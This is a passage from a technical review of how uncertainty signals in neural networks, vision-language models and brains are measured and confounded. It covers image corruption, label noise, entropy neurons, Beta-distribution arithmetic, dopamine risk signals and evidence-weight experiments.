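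A change in the estimate could explain why vacuity fell under noise. Light smoke made up 45 percent of the test images, and clean images of it had an average vacuity of 0.043, less than half the figure for heavy smoke. If the network called almost every noisy image light smoke, its accuracy would be about 45 percent and its vacuity might well be about 0.043, which is very close to the result for strong noise. Counting how often the network gave each answer under noise would test this. Cloud seems to have had a different effect, because Chodavarapu found that the network mistook cloud for heavy smoke. The labels came from the colours of the images, so the network may also have learned colour statistics that noise alters directly.

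Noise causes a similar problem in ordinary photographs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) corrupted images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset and found that noise inflated confidence more than any other family of corruptions did, with an average overconfidence of 0.38. The convolutional networks discussed earlier also grew more confident when contrast and variability rose together.

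### Corrupted images in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so an experimenter can measure their confidence from the confidence they state or from the probabilities of the words in their answers. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, 100 photographs of food with four possible names for each. Darkening the photographs to 15 percent of their brightness and adding noise cut the model's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.22, about the level of guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.029, and the average probability of the words in its answer fell by only 0.057.

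The word probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones well, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Under severe low light, they scored 0.62, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. A signal that works on clean and mildly degraded images can therefore fail on badly degraded ones.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, had found much the same in three older models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. On easy questions, stated confidence stayed fairly stable while accuracy declined. But the models also refused to answer more often at high severities, and refusals had no confidence rating. Average confidence at each severity therefore covers a different set of questions, and may have stayed high partly because the models declined the most doubtful ones.

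In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) show how often corrupting an image changes the answer as well as the spread. They tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. The table gives the change in entropy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer on the clean image | Answer on the corrupted image | Share of cases | Average change in entropy |
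|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.029 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.012 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 |

Multiplying each change by its share gives an average rise of 0.030. The 12 percent of cases where a right answer became wrong account for about 42 percent of that rise, so much of the apparent effect on uncertainty comes from cases where the answer also changed. The shares are higher than they would be for ordinary questions because Sui and colleagues chose questions that respond to corruption. Looking only at answers that stayed right would remove the change in the answer, but it would also select the images the corruption affected least.

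The extreme case is a black image, which contains no evidence. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave black images to MedGemma, a medical model from Google, with a list of diagnoses and an option to abstain. In the skin-disease task it chose the same diagnosis all 346 times. In the retina task it abstained all 256 times, but at least partly because of the prompt's layout. When the researchers listed the options in reverse, or moved the option to abstain to the middle, it never abstained on a black image.

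### Noise in the labels

Another manipulation leaves the images alone and replaces a fraction α of the training labels with classes drawn at random. If an image clearly belongs to one of K classes, its label is right with probability 1 − α + α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.5, the right class has a probability of 0.55 and each of the others has 0.05. The most probable class stays the same, but its probability falls from 1 to 0.55.

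Randomly flipping labels also makes every clear image equally uncertain, so the experimenter has to compare separate networks trained on labels with different amounts of noise. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) call random flipping a poor simulation of ambiguity because a simple hand-written final stage could reproduce its effect perfectly. In the example, that stage would halve each class probability and add 0.05.

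Label noise is more useful than image corruption for testing whether a method can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) require each measure to change with its own kind of uncertainty and stay constant when only the other kind changes. Without the second requirement, total uncertainty would qualify as a measure of either. They varied the label noise in one experiment and the amount of training data in another. They chose the type of noise carefully because some types may also raise epistemic uncertainty. No method they tested separated the two perfectly. For example, aleatoric estimates usually rose when the network had more training data.

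Whether epistemic uncertainty should stay still under label noise depends on how one measures it. In the example of the letter on the scale, the uncertainty of the average, s²/n, rises with the noise s. The usual measure for classifiers is the mutual information between the network's weights and the answer. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, approximate it by

Σₖ Var(pₖ)/(2μₖ),

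where pₖ is the probability that one sampled set of weights gives to class k, and μₖ and Var(pₖ) are its mean and variance over many samples. Suppose a network only counted n labels. The variance of each class probability would be about μₖ(1 − μₖ)/n, and the sum would become

Σₖ (1 − μₖ)/(2n) = (K − 1)/(2n).

With ten classes and 1,000 labels, mutual information is 0.0045 at any noise level that leaves no class with a probability near zero. But the variance for the right class triples between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, because μ(1 − μ) goes from 0.08 to 0.25. Mutual information should therefore hardly change in this test, while a measure based on plain variance should rise.

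Toure and Stephens ran the test with 10 to 50 percent of the labels replaced. They divided the percentage change in the epistemic measure by the percentage change in the aleatoric one, so a ratio of 0 means complete separation. The ratio stayed below 0.05 on pictures of clothes and on CIFAR-10 when they trained an entire Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights. It was between 0.74 and 1.97 on CIFAR-10 when they trained only a Bayesian final stage on top of a frozen, pretrained network.

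The small ratios are weaker evidence of separation than they appear if the aleatoric measure starts close to zero. If it rises from 0.1 to 1, an increase of 900 percent, the epistemic measure could grow by 45 percent and the ratio would still be 0.05. The large ratios show a clear failure of separation. Toure and Stephens attribute them to the frozen layers, but the two CIFAR-10 networks also differed in architecture, which may have contributed.

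### Images on which people disagree

To study real ambiguity, an experimenter can use images that several people have labelled and treat the share of people who chose each class as the known distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) does this with CIFAR-10H, which adds such labels to the CIFAR-10 test images. The images with the highest estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge included close crops and objects at unusual angles. Those with the highest estimated ambiguity were mostly of low quality or open to several readings, and people did disagree about them. Poor image quality is therefore still a possible confounder, so the experimenter should compare ambiguous and clear images that are equally sharp and bright.

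*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tests whether uncertainty measures can identify the images whose labels were not unanimous. Whether an image's labels are unanimous depends partly on how many people voted. If one person in ten would label an image differently, ten votes will still be unanimous 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some ambiguous images are grouped with the clear ones.

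Artificial images can be made so that their ambiguity is known exactly. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing systems that outline objects in images, includes pictures of a sphere with a blurred edge and three simulated raters who draw its border in different places. But the ambiguity occurs where the image is blurred, so a blur detector could also find it.

Inoshita and Ueno compared human disagreement and image corruption in the same networks. Ten people had voted on the emotion in each of 3,563 photographs of faces. The researchers trained five copies of a network. They measured aleatoric uncertainty by the average entropy of the copies' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between copies. They then applied 11 types of corruption at five severities.

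| Measure | Correlation with human disagreement | Score for telling corrupted faces from clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.657 | 0.599 minus 0.012, or 0.587 |
| Epistemic | 0.586 | 0.599 |

Each measure did better on its own task. The difference is statistically reliable in the first column and tiny in the second. Both measures rose under corruption. The epistemic measure's score ranged from 0.504 for elastic distortion to 0.688 for one kind of noise, and it did better on pictures with no face, at 0.754.

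Inoshita and Ueno call this a conditional separation and show that it has some practical value. They set a threshold that rejected 70 percent of the corrupted faces and counted how many ambiguous but clean faces it kept. The epistemic measure kept 18.0 percent, nearly twice the 9.8 percent kept using a single network's confidence. It still rejected more than four in five of the faces it should have kept.

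The rise in the aleatoric measure may be correct, because blur or noise can also make a face harder for people to read. The ten votes apply only to the clean photographs, so asking people to judge the corrupted versions would show how much ambiguity each corruption adds and how much of the rise that ambiguity doesn't explain.

Christensen and colleagues ran a similar comparison, testing 19 combinations of methods on medical scans, each outlined by four or five experts. As theory predicts, the aleatoric measure generally followed the experts' disagreement better and the epistemic measure detected altered scans better, but the result depended on the method. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, separated the two kinds of uncertainty most clearly.

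### Matched corruptions, sham noise and activation size

Corruptions with different side effects can also test source invariance. The experimenter sets the severity of each corruption so that all of them change the network's prediction equally, for example by lowering the probability of the right class from 0.95 to 0.70. An internal signal of uncertainty about the class should then be the same under noise, blur and low contrast, even though they shift the image statistics in opposite directions. Any measure that depends only on the output probabilities would pass automatically if those were fully matched, so the test is informative only for signals inside the network.

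Hao and Floresca came close to this design. They increased noise and blur separately until MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers fell to the level it would reach by always giving the same answer. In the retina task, the model gave a diagnosis for 64.8 percent of the noisy images and 16.0 percent of the blurred ones. But the match was loose, since 27 percent of all answers were correct under noise and 7 percent under blur. When the researchers counted all correct answers instead of only the confident ones, the share of noisy images given a diagnosis fell to 43.8 percent, while the share for blurred images did not change.

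They also trained probes to predict whether the model would abstain. Each probe compared images with the same corruption at the same severity, so it could not succeed just by measuring how corrupted an image was. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.99, while predictions based only on the true diagnosis scored between 0.55 and 0.77. Because abstention depended on the order of the options, the probes may have detected a tendency to abstain rather than uncertainty about the image.

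Error detection can transfer badly between corruptions. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* examines whether errors are easier to detect by checking whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, as well as its confidence. Under noise, the added check improved the detection score by 0.13 when the detector had trained on the same corruption, by 0.067 when it had trained on other corruptions that included other kinds of noise, and by 0.002 when the training data contained no noise.

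Sham noise changes the image as much as real noise but leaves the class evident. Suppose a network must distinguish two patterns of four pixels, and the evidence for the first pattern is the sum of the first two pixels minus the sum of the last two. Noise of (3, −1, 2, 4) changes this evidence by 3 − 1 − 2 − 4 = −4. Adding 1 to the first two noise values and subtracting 1 from the last two gives (4, 0, 1, 3), which changes the evidence by 4 + 0 − 1 − 3 = 0. In an image with thousands of pixels, such an adjustment hardly affects how noisy the picture looks. A signal that rises as much with the sham noise as with the original is responding to the noise itself.

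The network needs to be trained on both kinds of noise. Otherwise it cannot learn that the sham is harmless, and greater uncertainty would be a reasonable response. This training also makes corrupted images more familiar, which removes another rival explanation. Without it, a network may give wrong answers even when the evidence is still in the image. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) describes a model that recognised a liver lesion in a clean scan, then gave a wrong answer with similarly high confidence when the scan was corrupted but the lesion was still visible.

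The remaining confounder is activation size. The experimenter can measure it as the length of the activation vector, ‖h‖ = √(Σᵢ hᵢ²), and include it in the regression alongside the network's estimate. If the signal no longer changes with the noise when ‖h‖ is held constant, activation size statistically accounts for the change. But a network might represent its certainty through activation size, just as total spike count represented certainty in the cue-combination task. In that case, the regression would remove a real uncertainty signal.

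Halving the activations in one layer for a clean image can show whether activation size alone is enough to produce the signal, because it changes their size but not their pattern. In the example with cats and dogs, this would raise the entropy for the dog photograph from 0.18 to 0.81 bits. If a proposed uncertainty signal in a later layer rises as much as it does under noise, smaller activations are enough to explain the rise. The experimenter should halve the activations after any normalization layer, because such a layer would restore their original size.

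## Why binary and categorical outputs tie the variance to the mean

Halving the activations raised the entropy for the dog photograph by lowering the probability of "dog" from 0.97 to 0.75. With only two classes, the entropy can't change in any other way. Let y be 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", and let p be the probability of "dog". The mean of y is then p. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, y² always equals y, so the mean of y² is also p, and

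Var(y) = E[y²] − (E[y])² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), also depends only on p. Fixing the mean of a yes-or-no output therefore fixes its variance and entropy, so a mean-matched design is impossible.

A variance-matched design is still possible, because p and 1 − p have the same variance. For example, probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 both give 0.1875. But this test rules out little, because a unit would also pass if it tracked how far p is from 0.5 or the error probability of the best guess, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

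The constraint also applies to the sign-guessing task. Raising σ from 1 to 2 at μ = 1 keeps the mean of the readings fixed but lowers the probability of a positive reading from 0.84 to 0.69, so the mean of the answer changes. Random label noise has the same problem because it lowers the probability of the right class.

### What can still vary

With several classes, let yₖ be 1 if class k is the answer and 0 otherwise. The mean of yₖ is its probability pₖ, and its variance is pₖ(1 − pₖ). Two classes can't both be the answer, so the product yⱼyₖ is always zero and

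Cov(yⱼ, yₖ) = 0 − pⱼpₖ = −pⱼpₖ.

The list of probabilities therefore fixes every variance and covariance, as well as the entropy. But experimenters often fix only part of the list, such as the probability of the top answer, which lets the rest vary. With three classes and a top probability of 0.5, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.69 nats, when one other class has the remaining half, to 1.04 nats, when the other two split it equally. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.) At 0.69 nats two classes tie for the top answer, so an experimenter would keep the entropy slightly above that.

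| Probabilities | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 0.675, 0.1625, 0.1625 | 0.675 | 0.86 |

The first two rows also have the same probability of error, so a signal that differs between them can't be tracking difficulty alone. The first and third rows have the same entropy but different top probabilities. A signal that tracks entropy should differ between the first two rows but not between the first and third.

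When outcomes are numerical, the variance can change while the mean stays fixed. If a gamble pays b with probability p and a otherwise, its mean is a + p(b − a) and its variance is p(1 − p)(b − a)². An even chance of 9 or 11 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, while an even chance of 5 or 15 has the same mean and a variance of 25. Both gambles have an entropy of one bit, so comparing them also separates variance from entropy. O'Neill and Schultz varied risk in this way while keeping the average amount of juice fixed.

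### Temperature and entropy neurons

A classifier turns a score zᵢ for each class into a probability. With temperature scaling by a constant T, that probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

As *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, changing the temperature T changes the entropy but not the ranking of the classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the entropy is 1.02 nats. If the estimate is just the top-ranked class, temperature therefore changes the uncertainty while the estimate stays fixed. But the probability of that class also falls, so a signal that follows the change in uncertainty could still be tracking difficulty.

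Some language models have an internal mechanism of this kind. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that have large output weights but little direct effect on the scores. Their direct effect is small because they mostly write to directions of the model's final state that get almost no weight when the model computes the scores. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, about a dozen of the 768 directions are like this.

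The neurons work through normalization, which divides the whole state by its length before the model computes the scores. Suppose the part of the state that affects the scores has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4. The total length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so normalization reduces the first part to 3/5 = 0.6. If an entropy neuron extends the ignored part to about 9.5, the total length becomes about 10 and the first part shrinks to about 0.3, which halves every score, as setting T = 2 would.

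To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons to their average activation, first letting the normalization respond and then holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later supported this explanation with GPT-2 models that had no normalization, where setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their averages had almost no effect on the loss.

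An entropy neuron can raise the entropy of a model's predictions without its activation indicating that the entropy is high. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the repetition the model's predictions became much more certain, yet one entropy neuron became more active. Limiting its activation to its average during the first reading cut the entropy by up to 70 percent. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which slightly worsens correct predictions but reduces the penalty for confident errors. Someone who only correlated its activation with entropy in this experiment could conclude that it signals certainty.

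Later work found that these neurons do more than control temperature. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then had them complete the same sentence. In the small model Phi-1.5, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages. Of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5 percent switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3 percent when they replaced random neurons' activations instead. Of the answers that had matched the model's knowledge, 0.4 percent switched, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. These effects are small, but the researchers always took the most probable token, so a change in temperature alone would not have switched any answers.

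Entropy neurons also don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns them into assistants, even though that training changes their confidence.

### Varying a hidden score

An experimenter might try to avoid the constraint by varying the log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which many yes-or-no classifiers compute before the probability p. Since z can be any real number, its mean and variance can vary independently.

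If z is exactly 2, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If z is instead uncertain and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and variance 4, the probability of "yes" is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) over that distribution, about 0.78. The average is lower because the curve flattens near 1, so values of z above 2 raise it less than values below 2 lower it. The outcome's variance rises from 0.10 to 0.17 only because its mean falls.

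Raising the mean of z to about 3.1 would bring the average probability back to 0.88 and the outcome's variance back to 0.10. Two cases with the same mean log-odds can therefore have different mean outcomes, but once the mean outcomes match, the outcome variances match too.

### Second-order uncertainty and the Beta distribution

The spread of z doesn't change the next outcome's variance once the average probability is fixed, but it is still a real form of uncertainty, namely second-order uncertainty. A common way to describe it is the Beta distribution. If θ is the unknown probability of success, its density under Beta(a, b) is proportional to

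θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1).

A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean m = a/(a + b) and variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Each observed success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b, so a + b grows with the amount of evidence. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.05.

The probability of success on the next trial is the average of θ over its distribution:

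P(success) = E[θ] = m.

Any two distributions of θ with the same mean therefore give the same prediction, however wide they are. The law of total variance shows what happens to the width:

E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ) = (m − E[θ²]) + (E[θ²] − m²) = m(1 − m).

If uncertainty about θ grows while m stays fixed, the average noise term falls by the same amount. The width of the distribution is of no use to a network that predicts only one outcome from each source.

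The width matters as soon as there is a second outcome from the same source. If θ is the same on both trials and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the probability of two successes is E[θ²] = m² + Var(θ). Dividing by m gives the probability of a second success after a first:

P(second success | first success) = m + Var(θ)/m.

A single success therefore moves the prediction by Var(θ)/m, whether or not the distribution is a Beta.

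| Belief about θ | Next outcome is a success | Success after one success | Next two are both successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.490 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.509 |
| 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.700 |

All four beliefs give the same probability in the first column, but different probabilities in each of the other two. An experimenter can therefore measure a network's second-order uncertainty by showing it one more outcome or by asking for the probability of several outcomes together.

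*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* uses a version of the first approach for language models. It adds questions and model-generated answers to the prompt, then measures the average entropy left in the original prediction. For an ideal observer, the fall in entropy is a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty. The bound can be loose. Under Beta(7, 3), the epistemic uncertainty is 0.047 nats, but one further outcome lowers the expected entropy by only 0.004 nats. Language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, which shouldn't affect an ideal observer of this kind, so the method averages predictions over shuffled orders.

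Economists make a similar distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. Standard expected utility theory treats the two alike for a single bet, as long as the probability of winning is the same. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* reports that people who avoid risk are typically even less willing to bet when the probabilities are unknown. Ambiguous gambles also produced stronger responses in the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala. People can thus be sensitive to second-order uncertainty even when it does not change the chance of winning.

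### Dopamine neurons and reward probability

The p(1 − p) constraint has complicated a well-known claim that dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that respond to rewards, signal risk. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (2003) describes the original experiment, in which two monkeys saw pictures that predicted a drop of juice two seconds later with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The neurons' brief response to the picture increased with the probability. In at least a third of the neurons, activity also rose slowly until the juice was due. This rise was greatest at a probability of 0.5, and the researchers interpreted it as a signal of risk.

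Varying only the probability could not rule out a curved response to the expected reward, so the researchers also used pictures that predicted one of two amounts of juice with equal probability.

| Possible amounts (ml) | Mean (ml) | Standard deviation (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 or 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 0.15 or 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.175 |

The slow rise was greatest for the second pair, although the third had a higher mean. This is good evidence that the signal does not simply increase with the expected reward.

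Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, proposed a different explanation. On their account, the neurons signal prediction errors, meaning the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If the reward is worth 1 and arrives with probability p, the error is 1 − p when it arrives and −p when it doesn't. These errors average zero. But dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so they can't slow down nearly as much as they can speed up. If negative errors shrink by a factor d in the firing rate, the average becomes

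p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d)p(1 − p).

With d = 1/6, the value Niv and colleagues used, this is 0.21 at p = 0.5 and 0.16 at p = 0.25 or 0.75. Averaging over trials thus produces a p(1 − p) curve even if no neuron represents uncertainty on any trial. In their model, learning also passes each error back to slightly earlier moments on later trials, so the average activity climbs before the reward is due.

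The test with different amounts doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. For two equally likely amounts that differ by D, the errors are D/2 and −D/2, and their average after shrinking is (1 − d)D/4. This average is also greatest for the second pair.

A more informative test is to remove the picture before the juice is due. The reward remains just as uncertain, and the monkey also has to judge when it will come, so a signal of uncertainty should be at least as strong. But the slow rise was small or absent. Niv and colleagues can explain this, because slower learning makes the rise smaller in their model. As a further test, they suggest averaging over many neurons recorded on the same trial instead of over trials. A signal of uncertainty should rise smoothly within the trial, while prediction errors should appear as separate ups and downs left over from recent trials.

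Two later experiments also weaken the uncertainty explanation, but they don't refute it because they used different tasks from the monkey experiment. *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* found no significant change in sustained dopamine in rats when the probability of food fell from 100 to 50 percent. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* found that prediction error was the best fit for a similar rise during navigation.

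Other parts of the brain provide better evidence for a signal of reward uncertainty. White and Monosov (2016), in *Neurons in the primate dorsal striatum signal the uncertainty of object–reward associations*, compared a 50 percent chance of 0.25 millilitres of juice with a certain 0.125 millilitres. The mean was the same, and 44 of 45 neurons responded more to the uncertain reward. The researchers had selected these neurons for responding more to a 50 percent chance than to chances of 0 and 100 percent, but this did not require a weak response to the certain 0.125 millilitres. In another test with 20 neurons, the average responses to chances of 25 and 75 percent, which have equal variances, did not differ significantly. *A neural network for information seeking* reports similar neurons in two connected areas, the anterior cingulate cortex and the pallidum.

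White and Monosov also showed the monkeys unfamiliar pictures that predicted juice with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the neurons responded strongly to all three. As the monkeys learned, the response to the two certain pictures fell, while the response to the 50 percent picture stayed roughly the same. The monkeys must have become surer of that picture's probability too, so the neurons seem to have tracked uncertainty about the next outcome rather than second-order uncertainty. But the signal mostly disappeared when the picture vanished before the outcome, even though the outcome was still uncertain.

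### A p(1 − p) signal without an uncertain outcome

In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021) found a p(1 − p) signal in a task with no gamble. They recorded the magnetic fields of 22 people's brains during sequences of displays with orange and blue dots, which changed every 150 milliseconds. Participants tracked p, the share of dots in one colour. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, symmetrically around 0.5, so p and p(1 − p) were not linearly correlated.

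In half of the trials, p alternated between low and high values while p(1 − p) varied irregularly. In the other half, p(1 − p) alternated while p varied irregularly. Brain activity followed both rhythms, although the task never required p(1 − p). With displays of 100 to 900 dots, the researchers could decode p best about 327 milliseconds after a display appeared, and p(1 − p) best after about 419 milliseconds.

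Ren and colleagues argue that this signal can't be uncertainty about an outcome, because nothing was left to chance once the dots were on the screen. They attribute it to uncertainty about the share itself. A person who takes in only n of the N dots gets a sampled share with variance

V = [p(1 − p)/n] · [(N − n)/(N − 1)].

When 10 dots are sampled from 100, the standard deviation of the sample's orange proportion is 0.15 if half of the 100 dots are orange and 0.09 if 90 percent are. Uncertainty about a proportion can therefore have the same p(1 − p) shape as uncertainty about a single outcome, because each sampled dot is a yes-or-no observation.

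The argument against outcome uncertainty is convincing, but the one against difficulty is weaker. Ren and colleagues see little reason why a share of one half should be harder to estimate than one third. Yet people took longer to begin their answers as p(1 − p) increased, a delay that Ren and colleagues treat as a sign of uncertainty but that could equally be a sign of difficulty.

The signal could also reflect how mixed the colours are. Two dots picked at random from a large display differ in colour with probability 2p(1 − p), so a visual response to the mixture would have the same shape. Ren and colleagues statistically controlled for eight display properties, including colour variance across the whole screen. But that variance was closely related to the number of dots, so controlling for it doesn't rule out a response to the mixture of colours among the dots.

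Varying the sample size n can separate these explanations. In a very large display, taking in 40 dots instead of 10 halves the standard deviation of the estimated share without changing p or the mixture of colours. Experimenters can't directly control how many dots a person takes in, but they can set the number of observations a network receives.

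## Varying the number of examples at a fixed proportion

With a language model, the experimenter can put the observations in the prompt. One prompt might list four patients who took a new medicine, three of whom recovered. Another might list forty patients, thirty of whom recovered. Each ends with the question of whether the next patient recovered. The recovery rate is three quarters in both, but the second prompt contains ten times as much evidence. The experimenter compares the network's activations on the two prompts and looks for differences that the network's prediction doesn't explain.

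### Strength and weight

This comparison relies on an old distinction between the strength of evidence (how far it favours one answer) and its weight (how much of it there is). *Weight of Evidence*, a chapter on legal proof, attributes the concept of weight to the economist John Maynard Keynes. *The Weights of Evidence* (2012), an article on the burden of proof, argues that Keynes's concept properly applies only to deciding whether the evidence is ready for a verdict. This fits the arithmetic of yes-or-no outcomes, where second-order uncertainty doesn't affect the next prediction but determines how far one more observation would move it.

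Griffin and Tversky (1992) tested whether people give strength and weight their proper importance. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, includes an early draft of the experiment. Sixteen students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw various counts of heads and tails and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. After h heads and t tails, the correct odds are

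(0.6/0.4)^(h−t) = 1.5^(h−t),

so only the difference h − t matters. This difference is the sample size n, which is the weight, multiplied by (h − t)/n, which is the strength.

| Heads, tails | Weight, n | Strength, (h − t)/n | Correct probability | Median judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7, 2 | 9 | 0.56 | 88% | 77% |
| 11, 6 | 17 | 0.29 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19, 14 | 33 | 0.15 | 88% | 60% |

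The students were slightly overconfident after five heads in a row and far too cautious after the large, mixed samples. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the test with 111 people, who watched real dice and bet money on the answer. The gap between small and large samples with the same correct probability averaged 6 percentage points, compared with 21 in the original experiment. The 6-point gap would have been 12 without a correction for people's dislike of risk. The bias therefore seems to be real but smaller than Griffin and Tversky reported.

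Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, independently varied sample proportion (strength) and sample size (weight) in two perceptual tasks. Judging by response times, people gave the two equal importance when they chose, but they overemphasized strength when they rated their confidence. According to Boldt and colleagues, strength influenced confidence about three times as much as weight did in that study. They note that this can't be compared directly with the larger effect of variability in their own colour task, because weight is the amount of evidence, not its variability. A network could also respond properly to noisy examples but poorly to scarce ones, so an experimenter has to test the two separately.

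The coin task is also a useful control for checking whether a signal in a network reflects uncertainty or just the number of examples. The coin has only two possible rates of heads, 0.6 and 0.4, so the probability that it favours heads determines both the mean and the variance of the rate. An ideal observer has the same beliefs about the coin after 5 heads and no tails as after 19 heads and 14 tails. In a network trained on such coins, a signal of uncertainty should therefore be equal in all four rows of the table, while a unit that counts examples would rise from 5 to 33. The medicine's recovery rate, by contrast, could be anything from 0 to 1, so seeing more patients does make an ideal observer more certain of it.

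### Counts that give the same prediction

Equal proportions don't give equal predictions. Suppose every recovery rate is equally likely beforehand, which is called a uniform prior and corresponds to Beta(1, 1). After k positive examples out of n, the prediction for the next one is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This gives 4/6 = 0.67 for 3 of 4 and 31/42 = 0.74 for 30 of 40. The shorter list gives an estimate closer to the prior mean of 0.5, again because of shrinkage. The standard deviation of the rate is 0.18 for the shorter list and 0.07 for the longer one. Because the prediction and the uncertainty both differ between the lists, the activity of a unit that follows the prediction also changes with the uncertainty.

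To hold the prediction fixed, the experimenter has to choose counts for which (k + 1)/(n + 2) stays the same.

| Positive examples | Share | Prediction | Standard deviation of the rate | Prediction after one more negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.545 |
| 11 of 18 | 0.611 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.571 |
| 59 of 98 | 0.602 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.594 |

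Now the share of positive examples falls from 0.667 to 0.602, so the activation of a unit that tracks the share would fall along with the uncertainty. Going from 3 of 4 to 30 of 40 keeps the share fixed, and going down the table keeps the prediction fixed. A signal that changes in both comparisons can't depend on the share alone or on the prediction alone. A linear probe could still get a signal that falls with the uncertainty by subtracting the prediction from the share, because that difference shrinks from 0.067 to 0.002 down the table.

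### The effect of one more example

The last column of the table is a behavioural test of whether the network takes the amount of evidence into account. One further negative example should lower the prediction from 0.60 to 0.50 after three examples, but only to 0.594 after 98. By the same reasoning as for a further success, a failure lowers the prediction by

Var(θ)/(1 − m),

where θ is the unknown rate and m is the prediction before the new example. In the first row, this is 0.04/0.4 = 0.10. The experimenter can also work backwards, multiplying the observed drop by 1 − m to get the variance that the network's predictions imply. That value is a better target for a probe than the number of examples, because it reflects what the network does with them.

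A drop of 0.006 is hard to detect by sampling answers, because the experimenter would need about 13,600 answers to each prompt just to make the standard error of the difference as small as the drop. Reading the probabilities of the two answers directly avoids the need to sample. Adding five negative examples instead of one also makes the contrast larger, since the prediction should fall to 0.30 in the first row and 0.57 in the last.

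If the network's prediction drops equally in every row, its predictions don't reflect the amount of evidence, and a probe that can still tell the prompts apart is probably detecting their length. If the drop is smaller for prompts with more examples, as it should be, an intervention can test whether a proposed signal is responsible. If it is, setting the signal in the 98-example prompt to its value in the three-example prompt, before the network processes the new example, should make the drop larger.

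### Measuring the network's prior

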